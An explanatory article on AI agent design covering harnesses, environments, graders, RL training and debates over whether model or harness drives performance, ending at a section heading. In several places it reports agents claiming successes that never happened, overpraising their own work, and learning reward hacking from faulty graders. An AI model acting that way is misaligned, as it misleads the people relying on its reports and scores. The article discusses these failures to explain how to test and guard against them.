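# AI agents as software systems: how the harness and the environment shape training, testing and reliability

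## What an agent is made of and how it runs

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. People use agents to fix bugs, research questions on the web, process insurance claims or operate programs on a computer screen. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, write and repair software.

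An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software. The design of that software affects how well the agent works, what a test of the agent measures, and what a model learns when a laboratory trains it on agent tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the software.

### The parts

The *model* is a trained network that takes a context, which may include text, images or video, and produces an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a function that a program can call, and one call with one answer as the simplest case of an agent.

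A model by itself has no memory between calls, so whatever it worked out in one call is lost in the next unless a program puts it into the new context. It also cannot act, because it only outputs text. If it writes a request to delete row 12, the row stays until another program carries out the request. Nor does the model get any feedback by itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a model can correct itself only if other software carries the result of one action into the context for the next.

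That other software is the *harness*, the program around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. Some authors call it a scaffold. A *tool* is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as running a shell command, searching the web or updating a customer record. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the model requests a call by writing the name and arguments in a fixed format. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between proposing an action and executing it, because the harness can check, refuse or repair a request before running it. *Orchestration* is the part of the harness that organizes the work, including planning steps, retries and calls to other models or to subagents (agents that take on a piece of the job).

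The *environment* is what the agent acts on and observes, such as files, databases, websites, services and users. It also includes their starting state and the rules by which they change. The *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. It is separate from the agent, and in everyday use there may be no grader.

Definitions of the harness differ. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop that runs during the task, an interface for perceiving and changing an environment, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as a limit or a check of the result. A ten-line script that pastes every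 output into an ever longer prompt, with no limit on how long it runs, would fail the last two. The wider definition is more useful for experiments, because even that script affects what the model sees and when the run ends, and any score obtained with it depends on those choices.

The word "harness" also has an older use in testing. An *evaluation harness* is the program that runs a set of tasks, records what happened and adds up the scores. It can run agents built on different agent harnesses.

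"Environment" also has no settled definition. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, note that classical reinforcement learning counts the reward function as part of the environment. AI Engineer, summarizing a 2025 conference talk, likewise writes that an environment differs from a harness in having defined tasks and rewards. Keeping the task and grader separate from the environment is practical, though, because one simulated spreadsheet program can then serve hundreds of tasks, each with its own grader.

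### The loop

Zhang and colleagues write the working of an agent in symbols. At step t the agent has a state s_t, and one pass goes as follows:

1. The harness builds a context c(s_t) from the state.
2. The model samples an action a_t from π(· | c(s_t)).
3. The harness carries out the action, and the environment returns an observation o_t.
4. The harness combines s_t, a_t and o_t into the next state, s_{t+1}, and starts again.

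The symbol π stands for the model's *policy*, the probability it gives to each possible output given a context. An action may be a tool call or a plain message. Because the model samples its outputs, the same context can produce different actions, so an agent can fail at a task it previously completed.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, adds a stopping rule that the harness checks before every pass. The paper defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the action and updates the state, and one ends the run. The state here includes the history, the files, the agent's plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including every context, output, tool call and observation, as well as the final state.

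The policy depends on c(s_t), not on s_t. A fact from the third step of a long job can influence the fortieth action only if the harness has put it into the fortieth context or left it somewhere the model can look it up. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that reliability over long tasks is mainly a property of the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how much goes into c in a working product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as it stood in January 2026. Before the user's request, the context already holds instructions written for the particular model, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which shell commands run), rules on when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The harness doesn't control all of this, because OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and writes the system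 message. After each tool call, Codex appends the call and its output to the previous input and sends it all again.

OpenAI's interface can also store earlier responses on the server. Codex did not use that option, mainly to keep each request self-contained. Even if it had, the memory would be stored by the service rather than in the neural network.

A context that only grows will eventually exceed the model's *context window*, the most text the model can handle in one call. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the long list of items with a shorter one that represents it. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also checks after every tool result whether the context needs compacting. Any information lost in compaction is missing from the context for the rest of the run unless the model finds it again. In both systems, the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user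 without making another tool call.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a company gives an agent a support ticket. A customer, Ana Ruiz, has moved, and the ticket contains her new address and her email. The agent has four tools: search customers, read a record, update a record, and send a message. The harness allows at most twenty model calls. Each row of the table shows one pass through the loop.

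| Step | Harness | Model | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds the first context from its instructions, the four tool descriptions and the ticket | Requests a search for "Ana Ruiz" | Returns two customers of that name, with their emails |
| 2 | Adds both results to the context | Matches the email in the ticket and requests record 4417 | Returns the full record |
| 3 | Cuts the order history to save space and keeps the contact fields | Requests an update with the new street and city, but leaves out the postcode | Rejects the update because the postcode is missing |
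| 4 | Passes the error text on unchanged | Requests the update again, with the postcode from the ticket | Changes the record and returns the new version |
| 5 | Adds the new version to the context | Requests a confirmation message to the customer | Sends the message |
| 6 | Adds the receipt to the context, then finds no tool call in the model's output and stops | Writes a closing note that the address is up to date | Stays as it is |

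The model was able to pick the right Ana Ruiz only because the harness had left the emails in the search results. The database enforced the rule that an address needs a postcode.

At step 3, a harness that treats every failed call as a temporary fault would have produced a different run. It would send the same request three more times and, if those failed too, tell the model only that the tool is unavailable. This design is better for a dropped connection, because it fixes the fault without another model call. Here, though, all four requests would fail for the same reason, and the model would get no information about the postcode. It might then give up, try another route, or write a closing note about a change that was never made.

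Blindly repeating a request can also do harm when the first one arrived and only the reply was lost. A repeated refund request pays the customer twice, though resending an address does no harm.

Real harnesses contain many small rules of this kind. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early coding agent, ran a syntax checker on each edit the model proposed. If an edit was invalid, the harness discarded it, showed the model the error with the surrounding lines, and prompted it to try again. When the harness could not parse the model's output, it repeated the request until it received valid output, then dropped every error message except the first to keep the model's failed attempts out of the context.

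### The outcome and the agent's account of it

A run produces text and leaves the environment in some final state, and the two may not match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the *outcome* as the final state of the environment. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend checking the mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent an email.

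Macedo argues that a harness is necessary because agents that meet an obstacle can report a success that never happened, and that politely telling the model not to do this is the weakest remedy. In a post on harness design, Anthropic observed that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human would find it plainly mediocre.

For the address change, a grader should query record 4417. It should also confirm that the other Ana Ruiz still has her old address and that exactly one message went out, because an agent that updated both customers would pass a check of record 4417 alone. Some requirements can't be checked from the final state. An example test for a refund agent in Anthropic's guide checks the final state to confirm that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed. It also checks the trajectory to see whether the agent verified the customer's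 identity and finished within ten turns, and a second model judges whether the agent showed empathy. The guide warns against prescribing the exact sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not anticipate.

### An evaluation run and a training episode

To evaluate an agent on the address task, a tester needs the task, an environment that can return to its starting state, a harness, a record of the trajectory and a grader. In the order El Filali and Bedar describe, the evaluation program wipes and refills the environment, the harness runs the loop, and the grader then inspects the side effects. Without the reset, record 4417 would already hold the new address after a successful first attempt, and an agent that did nothing on the second attempt would pass.

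An episode of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, has the same parts. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a framework for building training environments, gives each environment commands to reset it, take a step and read its state, and runs it in an isolated container. Barber and Denain found that laboratories use the same environments for reinforcement learning, for benchmarks, and for collecting successful trajectories that a model then learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning is the main use, and an employee of one startup put the demand for it at ten to twenty times the demand for benchmarks.

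Training uses the verdict to change the model, whereas an evaluation only reports it to a person. In training, the verdict becomes a *reward*, a number such as 1 for a correct record and 0 for anything else, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that its policy earns more reward. The algorithm scores each attempt by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the expected reward. A positive advantage makes the outputs in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

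Two algorithms recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how far a single update can move the policy, and in practice it relies on a second learned function that estimates the reward to expect. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that second function. It has the model attempt the same task several times, and this *rollout group* supplies the baseline:

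A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor so that it is never zero. Say the model makes eight attempts at the address task and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why some of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

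The GRPO update is the same for agents as for single answers, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). An agent's trajectory is longer, though, with many actions and observations and often a single reward at the end.

First, *T2SPO* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every decision in an attempt the same credit, or advantage. In a successful run like the one in the table, the update without a postcode gets the same advantage of +1.7 as the update that corrected it. Training makes the mistake less likely only over many attempts, and only if the mistake appears more often in failures than in successes.

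The harness also affects what the model learns. The algorithm trains the model on its own outputs and uses the observations only as context. *ECHO* (2026) states that the advantage is assigned to actions given the contexts the model actually received. The model therefore learns to respond to context that the harness may have cut, summarised or reworded, and methods for training a model through a harness have to account for this.

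Because training and evaluation share the same parts, they also share the same defects. A faulty grader produces misleading scores in an evaluation, and in training the model learns *reward hacking* from it, which is earning a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

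### Where the ideas came from

The current form of the loop dates from *ReAct* (2022). Earlier prompting methods had language models either reason or act. *ReAct* expanded the action set from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the model could write a thought between actions. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the context and shapes the next action.

It is unclear whether interleaving thought and action caused the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the claim on tasks such as those in AlfWorld, a text-based household simulation, and found that the gains came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than from the interleaving. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This challenges an explanation of why the method helped models of that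 period. It doesn't challenge the cycle of reasoning, action and observation itself, which Codex still uses.

SWE-agent supplied the other idea, that a model needs an interface designed for it. Yang and colleagues called this the *agent-computer interface*, by analogy with the editors and search tools that help human programmers. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The best earlier system, which retrieved files and wrote a fix in one go, had solved 3.8%. A comparison on 300 of the tasks gives stronger evidence for the interface. Using GPT-4 Turbo in both cases, the agent solved 18% with the new interface and 11% with a plain Linux shell.

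Some results were counterintuitive. Showing the model a whole file instead of 100 lines at a time lowered the score from 18% to 12.7%. A search tool that showed matches one by one, as a human's editor does, also lowered the score, to 12%. This was worse than having no special search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context. GPT-4 Turbo and these percentages are long out of date, but researchers still use the method of holding the model fixed while changing the software around it.

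The vocabulary came later. *Harness Engineering* credits a series of articles by Trivedy, of the software company LangChain, with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" in early 2026. A harness may suit some models better than others, so the two contributions may not simply add up the way the plus sign suggests. Wang and colleagues therefore write the agent as a pair, (m, h), and include a separate term in their analysis for the interaction between model and harness.

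## Four views of what makes an agent work

Everyone in the field agrees that an agent needs both a model and a harness, but they disagree about which one currently limits agents. The answer determines where engineers should put their effort and what a test should measure. Conffab's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) compares this to an old argument in finance about how much of the $3 million a trader makes comes from her skill, and how much from having a job in which any competent person would have made the same.

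There are four common views of what makes an agent work. The *model view* is that the model matters most, and that better models will make most harness work unnecessary. The *system view* is that the model and harness should be built, tested and reported on together. The *environment view* is that there are too few good training environments and graders for agents. The *production view* is that only real use shows whether an agent works. Many people hold more than one of these views, and staff at one company, Prime Intellect, have argued for parts of three.

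### The model view

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave the purest statement of the model view when he said "the ideal harness is no harness" in a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a crutch that the field would eventually move beyond.

Noam Brown argues mainly from precedent. Before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called models like GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Then OpenAI trained models that reason before they answer. Developers could ask these models the same questions directly, and in many ways the extra machinery made the results worse. Brown expects the same to happen to the harnesses that developers now build around reasoning models, and to routers, the programs that choose which model handles a request. He thinks a harness is worth having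 if it improves a product today, but he warns against spending six months on something that the next model may make unnecessary.

He applies the same standard to tests. When people began to measure models by having them play Pokémon, he wanted OpenAI to run its o3 model with no harness, although o3 did not get very far without one. He considers a terrible score acceptable and thinks the right response is to build a more capable model rather than a harness that raises the score.

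He would still allow tools. In chess, for example, the model may call a tool to check whether a move is legal before playing it. He objects to letting the model take back a move after learning it was illegal, because a robot that has broken something can't take back the movement. In practice, "no harness" therefore means a very thin harness, since some program still has to run the legality check and return the answer.

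Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, plans on a similar assumption. In a February 2026 podcast, transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he said that his team builds for the model it expects in six months, and that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier. According to ayushjj's notes on the same interview, in *All insights*, the team can do engineering work now that might extend an agent's ability in some domain by 10 to 20%, or it can wait for the next model. The team has a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson" on its wall. Rich Sutton's essay argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But a team that rewrites its harness every six months still needs one, so Cherny's account fits a harness that keeps changing as well as it fits one that is disappearing.

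The model sees only the context that the harness builds, so anyone who holds the model view also has to explain how a model could take over that job. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect wants models to learn it in training. He favours *recursive language models*, which keep a long document or history out of the context and store it in a variable in a running Python session. The model writes code to search the variable, transform it or pass pieces of it to further model calls. The model then decides what it reads, instead of following fixed rules in the harness, and reinforcement learning can improve its decisions. The Python session, the stored variable and any limit on further calls remain ordinary software.

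Hagemann's colleagues have since built a product on this idea. In *Prime Agent* (August 2026), Karten, Zhang and Thomas complain that fixed tool formats and compaction date from earlier generations of models and force current models to work around their own harness. But they also say an agent's performance depends on both the design of the harness and the ability of a model trained around it, which is close to the system view.

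The SWE-agent team makes the best-known case for simplicity. Its original coding agent had a special interface that helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. A year later the team asked whether an agent could be a hundred times simpler and work nearly as well, and built mini-SWE-agent, whose central class is about 100 lines of Python. The agent's only tool is the bash shell. It runs every command as a separate process and adds each step to the history without trimming anything. On the project's page, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the team explains that more capable models no longer need much of the earlier apparatus. For example, it suggests that a user who wants the agent to open a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) tell the model to figure it out instead of programming a tool for it. The team also recommends the small agent for training, so that a model doesn't overfit to one elaborate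 harness. The benchmark's site, SWE-bench (2025), uses the agent in a leaderboard that compares models using only bash.

Some people support a common harness even though they think harnesses matter. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Florian Brand and a co-author who signs as JSD, writing for themselves, say that the choice of harness has the single biggest effect on overall performance in agent tests. This is a reason to hold it fixed when comparing models, and they recommend a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for that purpose. They warn that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. To find out the most that AI can do, they would test leading products such as Claude Code. A tester can therefore adopt mini-SWE-agent without accepting the rest of the model view.

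### The system view

Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, presents the system view from a working engineer's perspective. He describes the model as one input into a running agent and says that whenever the agent makes a mistake, the engineer should change the system so that the agent never makes it again. In the address task, an engineer who saw the missing postcode could make the postcode a required argument of the update tool, so that the harness would reject an incomplete request before it reached the database. The change takes minutes and will still work with the next model, whereas retraining is slow and most companies can't retrain the models they use.

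OpenAI engineers who had Codex write an application, including its tests and documentation, said their hardest remaining problems were designing environments, feedback loops and control systems. MPT Solutions' *The Model Doesn't Matter. The Harness Does* quotes them to support its argument for the importance of the harness. "Environment" here means the agent's workspace, which included access to a browser and the application's logs, so the remark is less relevant to training environments than the word suggests.

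Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that the same harness can help one model a great deal and hinder another, which is evidence that the contributions of model and harness don't simply add up.

Zhang and colleagues make the most developed argument in a May 2026 position paper defending what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. The thesis is that, when tasks are long and models are of comparable ability, the variance in a model's score across harnesses (HV) is often at least as large as the variance in scores across models within a given harness (MV). They say a factorial comparison under those conditions would refute the thesis if average MV exceeded average HV. Their own experiment, with three models in three harnesses, favoured the thesis.

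Supporters of the harness view answer the model view by pointing to products. As models improved, Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of its harness rather than removing them. *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet* (daniel-guooo) describes the same pattern in Anthropic's move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when some parts of a harness became less necessary and the useful engineering work moved to other problems. These examples show that harnesses survive, but not how much they contribute, since a company may keep a component that now helps very little.

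### The closed-loop argument

Zhang and colleagues also use control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback, to explain why the harness should matter so much. A heater on a timer is an *open-loop* system, because it runs the same way however warm the room is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on or off. In their account, the model is open-loop and the harness is the controller that closes the loop, since only the harness carries the results of actions back to the model. By this reasoning, a better model doesn't remove the need for feedback, just as a stronger heater doesn't help a timer hold a steady temperature.

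They define three quantities and assign all of them to the harness:

- *Stability* concerns progress towards the goal. Let V(s_t) be the distance between the agent's state at step t and the nearest state that satisfies the goal. A run is stable if E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t) at every step, so that on average no step takes the agent further away. Signs of instability include runaway loops and invented facts that lead to more invented facts.
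- *Context drift* measures how far the context has moved from the original task. It is δ_t = D_KL(p_t ‖ p_0), where p_t describes the content of the context at step t as a distribution of embeddings (numerical representations of text) and D_KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Zhang and colleagues read a fast rise as a sign that the harness is losing information the task needs.
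- *Control lag* is the delay before a correction arrives. If the harness detects a fault at step t_d and the corrective message reaches the model at step t_c, then τ = t_c − t_d. In the meantime the model goes on acting on a false picture.

In the address task, the harness passed on the postcode error immediately, so the lag was almost zero. The alternative harness, which repeated the request and hid the error, would never have delivered the correction.

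Their claim that the harness governs reliability over long tasks rests on these quantities. They concede that a more capable model will cause fewer faults, but say the response to a fault "does not improve when the model is upgraded."

### What the argument leaves to the model

This view is certainly right that every agent needs feedback from its harness, since no model can recover from an error it never sees. But every working agent gets some feedback. Even mini-SWE-agent returns the output of each command. The need for feedback therefore doesn't explain why one agent recovers more often than another.

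The definitions don't settle this either, because two of the three quantities depend on the model. The expectation in the definition of stability is an average over next states, and the next state depends on the action that the model samples. If two models in the same harness both receive the error about the postcode, one might add the postcode while the other resends the same faulty request until it runs out of steps. Only the first run would get closer to the goal, even though both use the same controller. Control theorists, too, treat stability as a property of the whole loop rather than of the controller alone.

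Context drift has a similar problem, because a model that asks for whole files fills its context with irrelevant text faster than one that asks for ten lines. Drift can also rise for a good reason, since the context should differ from how it started after forty steps of successful work. Control lag is a property of the harness, but only because the measurement ends when the correction reaches the model. It leaves out how well the model then uses the correction, as well as any faults that the model detects and the harness does not.

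Training can improve these abilities. For example, a laboratory might train a model on address changes with GRPO, in a harness that reports errors plainly. The model would succeed more often when it read the error and corrected its request than when it gave up, so training would make such corrections more likely without any change to the harness. Scale AI, which sells training environments, advertises tasks that require agents to maintain context, adapt mid-task and recover from errors. If such training works, a model upgrade can improve how an agent responds to a fault.

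Zhang and colleagues propose measuring *recovery rate*, RR(k), the probability that an agent returns to useful work within k steps of a detected fault. They intend it for comparing harnesses, but did not measure it in their experiment. A tester could also keep the harness fixed and change the model. If RR(k) rose, recovery would depend partly on the model.

This objection doesn't refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, because HV and MV are measured the same way regardless of what gets the credit for recovery. But both values depend on which models and harnesses are chosen. Picking models with similar scores makes MV small from the start, and including a deliberately poor harness raises HV. Zhang and colleagues list both difficulties as open questions: there is no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are, and they judged their models comparable from a leaderboard that mixes model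 and harness effects.

### The harness card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission for an agent include a *harness card*, a structured description of the harness in seven layers. This practical proposal doesn't depend on control theory. The right-hand column gives their entries for the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What the card describes | Example |
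|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, their formats and their error messages | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, search for the five most relevant ones |
| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries and delegation | Three attempts with growing pauses, return to an earlier checkpoint |
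| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | Full logs, ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on outputs and results | Self-checks, validation of outputs, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of allowed tools |

Comparing two cards can show that one agent had 50 steps and the other 200, or that only one checked its patches before submitting them, but not which difference caused a gap in the scores. To identify the cause, Zhang and colleagues accept two designs. A locked-harness comparison gives a clean ranking of models, but the ranking holds only for that harness. A factorial comparison needs at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the tasks, execution environment and stopping rules held constant, and can show whether the ranking changes between harnesses.

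Zhang and colleagues point out that people read leaderboards as rankings of models, and a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. They accept the objection that this separation is artificial in deployment, where customers buy a model and a harness together. They also admit that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from choosing a harness that favors its own model.

### The environment view

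The argument for environments is that, in reinforcement learning, a model practises only the situations the environment produces, and the grader's scores determine which of its habits become stronger. If the training database accepts addresses without a postcode, the model gets no practice at reading the error for a missing postcode. If the grader checks only record 4417, the model isn't penalised for changing the other Ana Ruiz's record. A better harness could catch some of these mistakes later, but the model would go on making them.

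In Sequoia Capital's interview with Hagemann and Will Brown of Prime Intellect, Brown uses "environment" in a wide sense that includes the task, the harness and the grader. He calls building environments the successor to data labelling. Laboratories want environments for work that models can't yet do well, so people have to specify what good work looks like, often as a list of yes-or-no questions that a judging model uses for scoring. Reinforcement learning then uses a lot of computing power to get more out of a small amount of expertise. A company can also use the environment to improve its prompts.

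The product itself can also serve as the training environment. Hagemann gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool. Its makers trained their Composer model inside Cursor, with access to the tools that users have.

Will Brown thinks the main obstacle to realism is the computing needed to run the simulation, not complexity, since anything on a computer can in principle be part of an environment. He recommends building only the parts that the agent will reach. The customer-service benchmark Tau2-bench, for example, uses a small mock database instead of millions of records. This saves a great deal of computing, but the designer has to correctly guess which parts the agent will reach, and a trained agent may find an approach that nobody expected.

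Supporters of the model view can accept much of this. In the Latent Space interview, Noam Brown recommended that developers consider reinforcement fine-tuning, further training on a company's own tasks, because the data stays useful when a stronger model arrives. He doubted that most harness code would stay as useful.

Some of the most prominent supporters of this view sell what they recommend. Prime Intellect sells training infrastructure and runs a public hub for environments, and Scale AI reports that nearly half of its new data training projects involve environments. Both companies gain if customers believe that environments are the constraint. Their interest is a reason to want independent evidence on how much a given environment improves a model, though it doesn't weaken the argument from reinforcement learning, which anyone can check.

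Models come to agent training with a lot of knowledge from text, and some skills carry over from one task to another, so the strict claim that agents learn *only* what their environments contain and reward goes too far. Noam Brown cites OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports, as proof that reasoning models can do very well where success is hard to verify. The example is evidence against the idea that models improve only at tasks with simple, checkable answers. But it doesn't show how OpenAI graded the reports in training, so it provides little evidence about whether good graders matter.

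### The production view

In a real company, whoever wrote the ticket about Ana Ruiz might mention only that she has moved and ask the agent to sort things out. An order might already be on its way to her old address, and everyone in the office might know to call the courier in such cases, although nobody has written this down. An agent that updated record 4417 correctly but didn't call the courier would pass the test, and the order would still go to the old address.

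Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, argue that this is normal in commercial work. Companies hand over loosely worded requests with constraints that outsiders can't see. Experts judge the results by several criteria, and both their standards and the needs of the business change. Most benchmarks, by contrast, use finished work with clear requirements and a fixed metric, and they aren't updated. Lu and colleagues therefore test complete products, such as Claude Code and Codex, on tasks from companies that already use agents in their main business. On this point they agree with the system view, since the customer gets the whole product and not just a model.

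METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has raised a related worry that agents may be much better at tasks software can grade than at tasks it can't. Tests made up of gradable tasks would then overstate how useful agents are. METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers this as a possible explanation for two seemingly conflicting results from early 2025. On METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks that take people about an hour, but in METR's own trial, AI tools slowed down experienced developers, even though many of the trial's tasks were about that long. METR has since asked the maintainers of software projects to review code that passed a benchmark's tests, and *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would not merge many of the changes.

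The blogger ezyang (2026) imagines an agent that keeps learning on the job, as a human engineer does. Such an agent would have to put a feature into production to learn from the experience, however long that took. A simulation that returns errors within a second still can't easily reproduce a complaint that arrives three months later from a customer who used the feature in an unexpected way.

Production is nevertheless a poor place for experiments. If complaints fall in the month after a company switches models, the cause may be the new model, a change to the harness or a run of easy tickets. The company can't rerun the month under the same conditions, and each failure harms someone. Schmid, in *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, suggests a shared harness as a partial remedy, so that users can try each new model on their own work. He too considers benchmarks misaligned with what users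 need.

*AlphaEval* is a compromise, since Lu and colleagues turned the companies' requirements into automated tasks that run in sandboxes. Their method supports a moderate version of the production view, in which a good test takes its tasks and standards from real work. Under a stricter version, in which only real use counted, no company could learn anything about an agent before releasing it.

### Where the views part

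The people who hold these views have seldom written them down as forecasts. The predictions below follow from their arguments.

| Question | Model view | System view | Environment view | Production view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a result comes from the harness? | Little, if the model is strong | As much as from the model, or more, among comparable models | Less than from training in the right environment | Tests can't tell, because use depends on the whole product |
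| Does that share shrink as models improve? | Yes, with each generation | No, because harder tasks need new harness parts | Yes, where training teaches the model the harness's job | No clear prediction |
| Does learning transfer to a new harness or environment? | Mostly | Partly, and model rankings may change | As far as the new setting resembles the old one | Poorly, until the agent has worked there |
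| How much fidelity does a test need? | Little, as a simple common harness is enough | The harness must be the one people will use | High, wherever the agent is likely to go | More than any simulation can offer |
| Can testers trust graders? | Largely, and models also do well where grading is hard | Yes, but a correct score still mixes model and harness | Only after strict checks, as models learn a grader's faults | Not without expert judgement |
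| Do test results predict results in use? | Yes, the best model will usually win | Only for the same model and harness | As well as the environment matches production | Weakly |

Running several generations of models in both a thin harness and an elaborate one would test the model view against the system view. The gap between the two scores should close with newer models if the model view is right, and persist if the system view is right. The experiment needs tasks that the newest models still often fail, because on an old benchmark the gap will close in any case once both scores approach 100%.

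A laboratory could test the environment view against the system view by taking a fault that engineers normally fix in the harness, such as information lost after compaction, and training a model to cope with it. If the model also coped in a harness it had never seen, training would have replaced that piece of engineering. If it coped only in its training harness, engineers would still have to develop the model and harness together.

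The environment and production views disagree about whether test scores will keep getting better at predicting results in use as tests become more realistic. If they do, builders of environments can keep reducing the difference between test results and real ones. But if the predictions stop improving while agents that pass still disappoint their users, the simulations are missing something in real work, and companies will have to measure it in production.

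## How much of a score comes from the harness

In spring 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested their Binding Constraint Thesis with three models (GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6) and three harnesses they built themselves. Each of the nine model-harness pairs attempted the same 100 tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that human reviewers have checked.

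The minimal harness gives the model its whole history and the raw text of any error. The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves the ones that look relevant, and retries failed tool calls. The full harness adds self-checks and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each pair passed, averaged over the two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
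|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

### Splitting the variance

Each score is the sum of the grand mean (58.1), a model effect, a harness effect and a remainder, which is the interaction between the model and the harness. The size of each part is the average of its squared values.

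The harness means differ from the grand mean by −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1 points, which gives a harness effect of 16.7 squared points. The model means differ from it by +0.1, +0.9 and −0.9 points, which gives a model effect of 0.6. Together, the two effects predict a score of 63.2 for GLM-5.1 in the full harness, but it scored 65.5, which leaves a remainder of +2.3. The interaction effect is the average of the squares of all nine such remainders, which is 1.8. The harness accounts for 88% of the total of 19.0 squared points, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

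Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance across harnesses (HV) is 18.5 and the average variance across models (MV) is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Wang and colleagues later proved that in a balanced grid, both averages include the same term for the interaction between harness and model. Here that term is 1.8, so HV is 16.7 + 1.8 and MV is 0.6 + 1.8. The interaction therefore doesn't affect which average is larger, but it pulls their ratio towards 1. Without it, the harness effect is about 30 times the model effect.

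### Close models and distant harnesses

Zhang and colleagues' thesis concerns comparable models, so they chose three that scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on a public coding leaderboard. The harness's 88% share therefore doesn't apply to agents in general. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness effect and the interaction would be unchanged, but the model effect would rise from 0.6 to 102 and the harness's share would fall from 88% to 14%.

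The harnesses, on the other hand, deliberately differ in context, tools, retries and checks all at once. The low scores also suggest that the shared limits were tight. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites a public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard score of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, a harness about as plain as the minimal one here. GPT-5.4, which is a year newer, scored only 55%. Zhang and colleagues allowed 4,096 output tokens per call and 50 steps per task, and their logs show runs in the minimal harness using up all their steps after finding a plausible fix. Some of the 10-point gain from the minimal to the full harness may come from coping better with these limits. If so, looser limits would shrink the gain.

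### Sampling error

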